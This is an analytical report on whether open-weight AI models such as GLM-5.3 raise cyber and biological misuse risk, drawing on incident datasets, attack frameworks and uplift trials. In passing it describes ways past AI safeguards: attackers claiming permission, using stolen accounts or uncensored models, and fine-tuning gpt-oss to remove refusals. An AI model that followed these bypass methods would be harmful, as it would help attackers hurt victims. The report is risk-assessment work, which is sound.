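By 6 October, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than five weeks, and Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert argued that day that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. Lambert thought attacks would clearly have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. Lambert also thought that people who warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented damage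 and were about to be proved wrong.

Then, in the second half of October, a burst of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed, which people online named "Black October". They included flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code, and a flaw that became known as PHP2Shell. On 25 October, Lambert and a colleague, Florian Brand, were already asking on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open-weight models (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*).

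Five days later, Lambert (2026) partly retreated in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert largely stood by the earlier post, "but I'm nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Lambert now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and thought that those who had soberly predicted this deserved more credit. Lambert's view changed more on how bad things could get without a disaster than on whether open-weight models would cause one.

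The wave of disclosures is weaker evidence than its name suggests. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, and often that a fix exists or is on the way, but not that anyone used the flaw or which model, if any, found it. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain, and news of a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. But Lambert links neither event to GLM-5.3, and notes that thefts from such exchanges have a long history.

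#### What the release could test

Critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Wiblin came very close to predicting one, so the objection fails for at least one prominent person. It applies better to Anthropic. The company's warning gave no date or level of damage, so almost nothing that happened in September or October could have refuted it.

A larger problem is that Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about attackers getting Mythos Preview itself, when few defenders had used anything comparable. GLM-5.3 became downloadable nearly five months later, after defenders had used Mythos Preview and other models to find and fix many flaws. We can't infer from the quiet weeks that followed what would have happened in April. This counts against Lambert's claim as much as against the warnings, because Lambert also used autumn evidence to judge a hypothetical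 spring release.

Chmura's forecast is easier to check because it concerns how often attackers exploit flaws that already have a fix. Epoch AI's experiment shows that a cheap model can help them exploit such flaws. Confirming the forecast would require evidence that these attacks had increased by more than the existing trend.

Other writers had already identified GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, as the turning point. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported that security researchers saw GLM-5.2 lowering the barrier for malicious hackers, and that it cost roughly half as much to run as leading closed models. In July, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private agents could transform cybercrime by helping with many of its tasks at once. If these writers were right, the effect should have begun before GLM-5.3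 and built up gradually, so comparing the weeks before and after GLM-5.3's release might miss it.

### Why so little harm was visible

Five weeks without a known disaster should change a forecast somewhat, but not very much. Take someone who thought on 28 August that the severe warnings had a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that if they were right, there was a 30% chance of a serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, and that if they were wrong, the chance was 5%. Seeing no such attack would lower this person's confidence to 42%:

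0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

If investigators could link only half of such attacks to the model, confidence would fall only to 47%. A longer period without a linked attack would lower it further. If the chances of a publicly linked attack within six months were 80% and 20%, six months without one would lower confidence to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on how soon the damage should have appeared and whether anyone could have recognised it.

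**Too little time** is a strong explanation for the lack of reported attacks up to 6 October. Attackers had to obtain hardware or a host, learn to direct the model and choose targets. Epoch AI's researchers, who had $100,000 to spend, needed extensive preparation before their attacks became cheap. Victims may also take weeks to discover an intrusion. But this explanation gets weaker every month, and by early December the weights had been public for 14 weeks.

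No attack has been attributed to GLM-5.3, but criminals could have used it in many ordinary attacks. Victims usually see an attack without seeing what produced it, and when someone runs a model privately, its developer has no record of the use. A catastrophe would be much harder to hide. If a power grid or a country's hospitals failed, everyone would notice, even if investigators never identified the model. The lack of such events is therefore better evidence about catastrophic misuse than the lack of attributed attacks.

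The defenders' head start probably helped too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mozilla is an unusually active defender and had already used Mythos Preview, the better model, to repair Firefox, but GLM-5.3 still broke into all six of the later versions that Epoch AI tested. Smaller organisations had less help, and many wouldn't have installed all the available repairs.

There is more direct evidence that the other steps of an attack hold attackers back. Lambert gives the example of the Firefox experiment, where a working attack would still require someone to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. After that, an ordinary criminal has to turn stolen files into money, and someone who wants to cause mass harm has to get from the browser to a system where an attack could cause it. GLM-5.3 isn't reliable at these longer sequences, since it completed only three of Irregular's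 13 scenarios even once.

Saxe agrees that no single task holds back most cybercrime. Criminals can already buy access to victims and hire services, so a better tool for one step might change little. But Saxe argues that a private agent could speed up several steps and let one person manage a team of hacking agents, which could matter more. Suppose an attack has four stages that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance. The attack then works about 6% of the time. Making one stage certain raises this to 12.5%, while raising every stage to 80% gives 41%. On this view, harm has been limited so far because the models still do some things badly, and each improvement in long tasks would remove some of that protection.

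The short time since the model's release and the steps attackers still have to complete seem to explain most of the lack of a catastrophe up to October. Both are temporary to some degree. The lack of a catastrophe still counts against the strongest warnings, because a model with roughly Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits did not make it easy for whoever downloaded it to cause one.

### The case for an open shield

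Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as helpful to defenders, writing in its announcement that an open world also needed "an open shield". It released OpenVuln, a service that searches code for flaws, and offered to have a GLM model check open-source projects for their maintainers. It also published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found, including some in Linux and other widely used software. Over 1,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

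*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that such a model can let companies search their systems more cheaply. A downloaded model also keeps sensitive code in-house and requires no approval, which is why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Vonk adds that nobody can take it away, raise its price or change it without the user's consent. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access for more than two weeks in June. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders.

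Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. There is a good argument for this when both sides have the same model. If defenders search their software first and fix what they find, attackers who search it later with that model will find less. Defenders barred from the strongest models have to protect software against attackers who ignore such restrictions.

But the 2,436 flaws don't show that Z.ai needed to release GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai published the record on 14 August, when only selected partners could use the model. It could have kept the weights private while it continued to search for flaws and offer OpenVuln as a service. Releasing the weights specifically helps people who can't use such a service, for example because their code is confidential or they don't trust the company. There may be many such people, since many organisations would hesitate to send their code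 to a foreign AI company.

The argument also assumes that defenders can repair flaws as fast as models find them. Many maintainers were already overloaded in the spring, and a free tool for finding flaws brings them more reports but no more people to handle them. Each public repair can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment shows. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed no more than two days to produce an attack. If a repair becomes public right after a weekly release, attackers may have about five days to exploit the flaw before the next one.

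Defenders can shorten that window without restricting models. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release sooner, and not publishing repairs together when the flaws could be combined into a single attack. Even when source code is private, an update can reveal what was repaired. Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview can work out what changed in a Windows update from the finished program, though Epoch AI hasn't tested open-weight models on this.

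A July article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, went further and called the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It advised governments to focus less on rules for leading models and more on strengthening government and private computer systems. The head start from restricting Mythos Preview lasted less than five months, which supports the advice to strengthen systems. Restrictions can still be useful, because Mozilla and others made many of their repairs during those months.

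At the end of October, Ament and colleagues warned that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at hacking, based on the company's early test results, even though Moonshot said it had limited the model's offensive ability. Moonshot released the weights within a week, and in early December Raschka still ranked K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model in general ability. Anyone who had kept a copy of GLM-5.3 could now use both models together.

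## Who attacks with AI, and whose models they use

If the risk of misuse were already shifting to small actors with downloaded models, the record of real attacks should show three changes, which could happen separately. More attackers would have little skill of their own. More would use open-weight models, especially after the end of August 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Each attacker would also do more harm, because agents let one person do work that used to take a team.

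In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset that helps to check this. Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has reported, and whose attackers are known or credibly thought to have used AI. By 17 November 2026, the dataset had 289 entries going back to 2023.

| Year | Published cases | AI did attack work | Share |
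|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column combines 25 cases in which AI ran the attack on its own with 67 in which it worked semi-autonomously. In the other 197, AI only assisted people, for example by faking a voice. These assisted cases rose from 67 in 2025 to 98 in most of 2026, while the autonomous and semi-autonomous cases rose six-fold. Publicity may explain some of the difference, since an attack by an AI agent is more newsworthy than a phishing email that a chatbot polished.

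The dataset grades each case by its evidence. A case is confirmed if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts. It is strong if a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as code that looks machine-written. It is suspected if the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's word. About half the cases (146) are confirmed, 110 are strong and 33 are suspected. But 201 of the 289 cases each have only one independent publisher, so nobody else has checked most of the dataset.

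Reports name the model in only 119 of 289 cases, too few to settle what kind of model attackers prefer. Because the model is unknown in the other 170, open-weight models could account for up to 59% of all cases even if every named model were closed, and for anywhere from 41% to 100% if every named model were open-weight.

The headline counts don't divide the cases by type of attacker either, but the names of the entries give some idea of the early years. Of the 27 cases from 2024, ten mention faked voices or video, eight mention ChatGPT and none mentions an open-weight model. The ChatGPT users included groups linked to the Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean governments. Two entries from early 2025 involve teenagers and AI-written programs, though both have the lowest grade, and a confirmed entry from March 2025 involves a novice who built malware. States and novices were therefore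 using AI well before anyone could download a model that hacked as well as GLM-5.3.

### From a state's own software to free downloads

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group breached some of them, and Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, according to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025).

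In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined this group for Anthropic alongside 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The group used AI for 30 attack techniques, which was not unusual, since several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more. It stood out because of the software its operators had built around Claude, which let the agent explore a network, decide what to try next and continue from one stage of the attack to another. People still set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data.

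Within a year, attackers could download similar software for free. Miessler's second dataset lists 154 open-source frameworks for AI agents that attack computer systems. Security professionals build these frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Attackers have used 14 of the frameworks in real operations, and seven have been linked to confirmed breaches. Miessler counts 26 groups of attackers among the users.

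The most widespread framework is ARTEX. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). In one case in the AI Incident Database, ARTEX agents reportedly used stolen credentials to get into the Microsoft 365 systems of customers of the software company ConnectWise.

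ARTEX's developer withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October, after security firms linked it to state-aligned intrusions. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a count of the web pages from which operators control ARTEX, which researchers identified by their shared icon. Fewer than ten new pages appeared each week in August, but between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week after the withdrawal. An English translation of ARTEX went up on GitHub the same day the original came down, and by 24 November users had copied it there more than 6,900 times.

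Of the 8,427 control pages that the researchers found between June and late November, 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. These pages can't be read as a count of new attackers, because many belong to researchers and professional testers, and an operator who moves to another server counts twice. Half the pages were reachable for no more than eight days. The icon also identifies only the framework, not the model an operator has connected to it.

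An intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in December shows how easily attackers can replace one framework with another. The attacker was searching an internet provider's subscriber records, including names and addresses, about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and planted programs for controlling three more of the provider's servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft traced the operation to CyberStrikeAI, another framework for penetration testing, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). CyberStrikeAI's owner discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it, but this attacker had already switched to a modified ARTEX. Microsoft didn't identify the attacker or the model, and couldn't tell how the attacker and the AI had divided the work.

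Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) found both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with frameworks of this kind. The frameworks can find and exploit simple flaws, but they work fast and leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. One group linked to the Chinese government was building its own. Free frameworks have therefore given small actors something that only a state-backed group was known to have in 2025, though states can also use them and improve on them.

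### How much skill attackers still need

Anthropic's study of banned accounts suggests that more people with modest skills are attempting live attacks. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for what the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. But low- and mid-skill users also increasingly wanted help during live operations, whereas most accounts had used Claude to prepare for attacks.

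An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because Claude graded skill from each attacker's prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion in August 2026. It concluded that attackers' existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI, based on files that attackers had accidentally left exposed online, including records of their conversations with AI agents. Skilled users built effective attack platforms or found a series of previously unknown flaws. Unskilled users could make working malicious tools but had trouble improving or repairing them.

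| Operator | Skill, according to Talos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of tools for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but struggled to get the model to continue |
| French-speaking thief of credentials | Novice-to-intermediate developer, intermediate operator | Took data from 54 systems on a list of 9,180 |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly working partly with permission | Junior-to-intermediate | Tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site without success |
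| Operator of a bulk-email scheme | Experienced with email, novice-to-intermediate developer | Email authentication never worked, and Gmail began limiting the messages |

None of these results comes close to a catastrophe, but the same people probably couldn't have achieved some of them without AI. The French-speaking thief showed no ability to find new flaws but turned published research into a working operation. The thief got data from only about 0.6% of the listed systems, which was enough because a program did the work and the thief didn't care who the victims were.

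Talos and Anthropic measured different things, so both can be right. Anthropic's score rises when someone requests dangerous help that could have serious consequences, even if the attack never succeeds. Talos looked at what attackers built and what happened as a result. Together, their findings suggest that AI has increased the number of people who attempt serious attacks by more than it has increased an unskilled person's chance of success. Free frameworks could change this, because they contain some of the knowledge that Talos's novices lacked.

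### Why attackers haven't all switched to open-weight models

Most of the attackers in Talos's files used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). They had little reason to switch to open ones. Talos found that the closed models' safeguards were weak and that many attackers got what they wanted by claiming to have permission. Some also appeared to be using stolen business accounts, so they were not paying for the better models themselves.

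Two attackers did turn to models with fewer restrictions. One, a Spanish-speaking operator in Talos's files, targeted cryptocurrency apps. After a model refused to help, the operator tried for a long time to persuade it, then switched to an "uncensored" model that completed the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, including records of more than 1,300 users.

The other is the best-documented attacker to have relied on an open-weight model. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who had a DeepSeek model find targets and start attacks without further instructions. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) adds that the operator was probably working alone and had 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. This small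 actor had some skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the operator claimed to be a security researcher specialising in compiled programs.

OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the AI's own attacks failed because it could not get past login checks. The operator then used conventional methods to steal data and run commands on victims' machines. DeepSeek may have helped find victims, but the confirmed harm came from a skilled person's attacks.

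It is uncertain whether safeguards drove this operator to DeepSeek. According to the OECD's summary, they did, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the operator made only limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and used Claude Code mainly to test connections. The operator may have used DeepSeek's own service, in which case DeepSeek could have seen the requests.

Still, these two cases are the first direct evidence among attackers for Gomes's argument that restrictions push people towards models nobody supervises. They also suggest that the effect has been small so far because few attackers need an alternative when a closed model will help anyone who claims to have permission. If attackers later use open-weight models more, this could therefore be partly because safeguards on closed models have improved.

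Open-weight models are also helping large actors. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* summarises a study by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and users can adapt them. But TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and it can't rule out that the groups would have increased their attacks anyway.

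### One thief and more than 400 organisations

A much larger theft came to light on 30 November 2026. *React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, describes an attacker who stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 400 organisations. The victims included the investment firm SoftBank and Harvard University, according to Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*. CloudSEK had got into the attacker's systems and recovered a log of the thefts.

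Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, whose skill is also unknown. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) describes a single operator who wanted money, dates the main campaign to 9–19 November and reports over 19,000 affected machines. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) adds that the attacker checked which credentials worked and stockpiled the valuable ones.

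CloudSEK identified six AI tools in the operation, each with its own role. The attacker ran at least some requests on Claude through stolen accounts, so the victims paid for those requests, which looked to the provider as if they came from existing customers.

This thief's 400 organisations and the Chinese state group's 30 or so targets aren't comparable measures of harm per attacker. The state group chose particular organisations for espionage, while the thief took whatever was available from servers with a well-known flaw. A fix for that flaw had existed for almost a year, and ready-made attack programs were widely available. Conventional software could have automated a good part of the theft, so the marginal risk from AI may be much smaller than the total of 400 suggests. The organisations that hadn't installed the fix were also better able to prevent the theft than either incumbents or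 open-weight developers.

Google's November report has a more direct example of AI doing skilled work. On an exposed server, its analysts found a system of several agents that turned newly published software fixes into attacks and then carried them out. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims. Notes in Russian described the system as a pilot, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't say who the operator was or how skilled they were.

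The system was connected to several leading models and several that ran locally. An attacker who combines models this way, like the thief with six tools, is hard to classify as a user of either closed or open-weight models. If the attacker uses each model for what it does best, blocking one may only slow the attack.

| Case | Who was behind it | Skill | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Built its own agent software | Claude | Breached some of about 30 targets |
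| DeepSeek campaign, 2026 | Probably one person, in China | Self-described security researcher | DeepSeek and others | AI's attacks failed, manual ones worked |
| Automated attack server, 2026 | Unknown, notes in Russian | Unknown | Several leading and local models | Stolen data on the server |
| Internet provider, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Access to subscriber records |
| React2Keys, 2026 | Unknown, seeking money | Unknown | Claude and others, across six tools | Over 50,000 credentials from over 400 organisations |

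None of these reports names GLM-5.3, and the DeepSeek and espionage cases happened before its release. Google also found that the number of software flaws disclosed and exploited nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers used 22 previously unknown flaws in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out too late to have caused that rise.

### Attacks that leave no record

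Investigators see attacks that use hosted models much more clearly than attacks that use open-weight models on private machines, which providers cannot monitor. All 832 accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude, because Anthropic can ban only its own customers. Talos got its conversation records from tools that connect to cloud-based models. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its May 2026 edition that its findings came from Gemini, its own research and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

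The invented example below shows how much this can distort the record. Attackers carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models each year, while attacks with private open-weight models rise from 1,000 to 3,000. Investigators identify the model in 1% of the attacks with private models and in a larger share of the others.

| Invented case | Closed-model attacks identified | Open-weight attacks identified | Open-weight share of the record | True open-weight share |
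|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 10% of closed-model attacks identified | 100 | 10 | 9% | 50% |
| Second year, still 10% | 100 | 30 | 23% | 75% |
| Second year, providers now identify 40% | 400 | 30 | 7% | 75% |

In the last row, attacks with open-weight models triple, but their share of the record falls because providers have got better at catching their own customers. The number of identified open-weight cases is a better indicator because it triples in both versions of the second year. That number would also be misleading if investigators became better at recognising models on private machines.

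Published cases are also only a small part of what providers see. Anthropic had detailed information on 832 banned accounts from a single year, only some of those it banned. *AI Hacking Incidents* has 289 cases from all sources over almost four years. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one attacker can have several accounts and many accounts never reach a victim, but the difference is still large.

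The record also overrepresents careless attackers. Talos could study its subjects because they had exposed their own files, and the automated attack system Google described was also on an exposed server. A disciplined group that runs its own model and protects its servers would leave much less evidence. Such a group would also be better placed than most to cause a catastrophe, so the record is least informative about some of the most dangerous attackers.

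Criminals' false claims about their models create a smaller error in the other direction. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a hacking service whose makers claimed it was an independent model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. Some attacks that seem to come from a private model may therefore pass through a large developer's service, where the developer could stop them.

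### From theft to catastrophe

Most of the cases involve theft or fraud. They are little evidence of how often someone will try to cause mass deaths, because thieves have no reason to destroy their victims' systems, which they need to keep working. Password theft could increase greatly without any increase in attempts at catastrophe.

Some of the cases involve systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The 2025 state group got into critical infrastructure in several countries, and the FBI's warning about ARTEX included energy and healthcare organisations. An October 2024 entry describes CyberAv3ngers, a group that used ChatGPT to research the small computers that control industrial equipment. Shutting down an energy company's power stations takes much more than getting into its office network, but an attacker who wanted to do so could start there.

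The lack of a catastrophe so far rules out only quite high rates. If attackers using AI caused catastrophes at random, at an average of one a year, the chance of seeing none in two years would be about 14% (e^−2). At an average of one every ten years, it would be 82% (e^−0.2). Two quiet years are fairly good evidence against a yearly catastrophe, but hardly any against one every ten years, which would still be terrible. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the agents available to attackers are improving quickly.

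Disruption of essential services would be a more useful warning sign than the number of stolen credentials. In late November 2026, cyberattacks hit at least six banks in Ghana, and the central bank halved the limits on bank transactions and capped mobile payments for the first time. Cimpanu, who reported the attacks, doesn't connect them with AI. If investigators found that a small group had used AI agents to attack all six banks, that would be stronger evidence of growing catastrophic risk than another theft on the scale of React2Keys.

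## Biological weapons: when the model is not the main cost

A biological attack is one of the few ways a small group could kill a very large number of people, because a disease can spread far beyond those first exposed. But the group would need much more than software. It would have to obtain materials and work in a laboratory for weeks or months without ruining the experiment. Cheap models matter here only to the extent that they can supply what this work requires.

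The best historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. Its members included trained scientists, and it had enough money to buy a Russian military helicopter. In the early 1990s the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but its sprayers kept clogging and, as OODA Loop recounts, the strain it had bought from a commercial firm was harmless. The cult turned to chemical weapons instead, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

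The cult could probably have learned from a good model that its strain was harmless, but it would still have had to obtain a dangerous one. A model might also have helped explain why the equipment failed, though someone would still have had to build and test something better.

Practice in the laboratory is harder to replace. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), the main study of the cult's programme. At the study's launch, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A model would not have fixed the cult's management either. Its leaders broke off the main project to pursue others, and its scientists ate poorly and slept little.

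*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model most directly improves skill and knowledge. Aum had plenty of money and infrastructure but was weaker in skill and knowledge, so better advice would have helped, though bad organisation might have wasted it.

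One cult is not much to generalise from. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) considers Aum important partly because there are so few cases. Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt of this kind, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. US investigators attributed those to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have had the experience that Aum lacked. Bleek also concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult, so a similar group might have many chances to benefit from better advice.

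### What a free model would save

If inference is 1% of the cost of an attack, a drop in the model's price can save the attacker at most 1%. If expertise is 80% of the cost and the model is capable enough to replace all of it, the attacker saves 80%. The table shows the savings from price and ability separately for two hypothetical attacks that each cost 100 units without a model.

| Invented costs | Hacking campaign | Biological attack |
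|---|---|---|
| Knowledge a model can supply | 80 | 20 |
| Hands-on laboratory skill | 0 | 30 |
| Materials, equipment and everything else | 20 | 50 |
| Total without a model | 100 | 100 |
| Total if a model supplies the knowledge for 1 unit | 21 | 81 |
| Total if the model is free | 20 | 80 |

Getting a capable model cuts the hacker's costs by 79% and the biological attacker's by 19%. Making the model free then saves the hacker about 5% more and the biological attacker about 1%. A model's capabilities and whether anyone supervises its use therefore matter much more for a biological attack than the price of tokens.

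Cheap inference also helps hackers because an agent whose attack fails can often try again within minutes. Repeating a failed laboratory experiment can take weeks of work and more materials, however cheap the advice was.

The table is misleading in one respect, because it puts a price on laboratory skill that a small group may be unable to buy at any price if every person it approaches might go to the police. If a model could replace the skilled person, the group might save little money, but an attack previously out of reach would become possible. So it matters a great deal whether the 30 units of hands-on skill really are beyond a model's help.

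### Good answers, but little success in the laboratory

Models help novices a lot on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use leading closed models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them. The study's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was a little more than three times as high.

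Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

The models made no clear difference on one long virology task for which every participant received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right literature. The result is shaky because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to answer. But if their explanation is right, models help novices partly by finding the papers they need.

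This kind of help seems to have grown as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials with human participants. In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. In a later trial, Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold.

Laboratory results have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run by the research organisation Active Site. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble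 the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials and had no human teacher.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

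Novices apparently struggled to tell good advice from bad. On the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

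Too few people finished for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect, so it does not show that models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, their best estimate is that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A moderate benefit is therefore quite possible, but a fivefold one looks unlikely for those models and users.

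The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core tasks. Respondents in the same forecasting project thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit how much the uplift would raise the risk.

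The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by providing a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. In other ways it may understate the danger. Participants could use the models only during sessions, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. The models are also old, mostly released in the first half of 2025. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so anyone can now download a model with greater general ability than those the participants used.

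#### People who already know some biology

People with basic university training in biology may be a greater concern than lone novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that they may gain more from the models because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but nobody in their trial had much experience.

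Coding agents could make the difference larger. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that agents can now do some biological design work on their own, which opens specialised software to more people. They also let experts test far more designs than before, which matters for a group like Aum, whose members included scientists. In a METR (2026) reflection, one of the trial's co-authors urges researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now, because these are much harder to run than trials with novices.

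### From gpt-oss to the open-weight models of 2026

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Developers had usually reported how often such a model refused harmful requests, but that rate applies only to the published version, which an attacker can modify. To judge the biological risk, OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version itself before release, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

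They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology skills, with specialised data and access to a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. Small actors don't have those resources, but they could use the modified model if someone published it.

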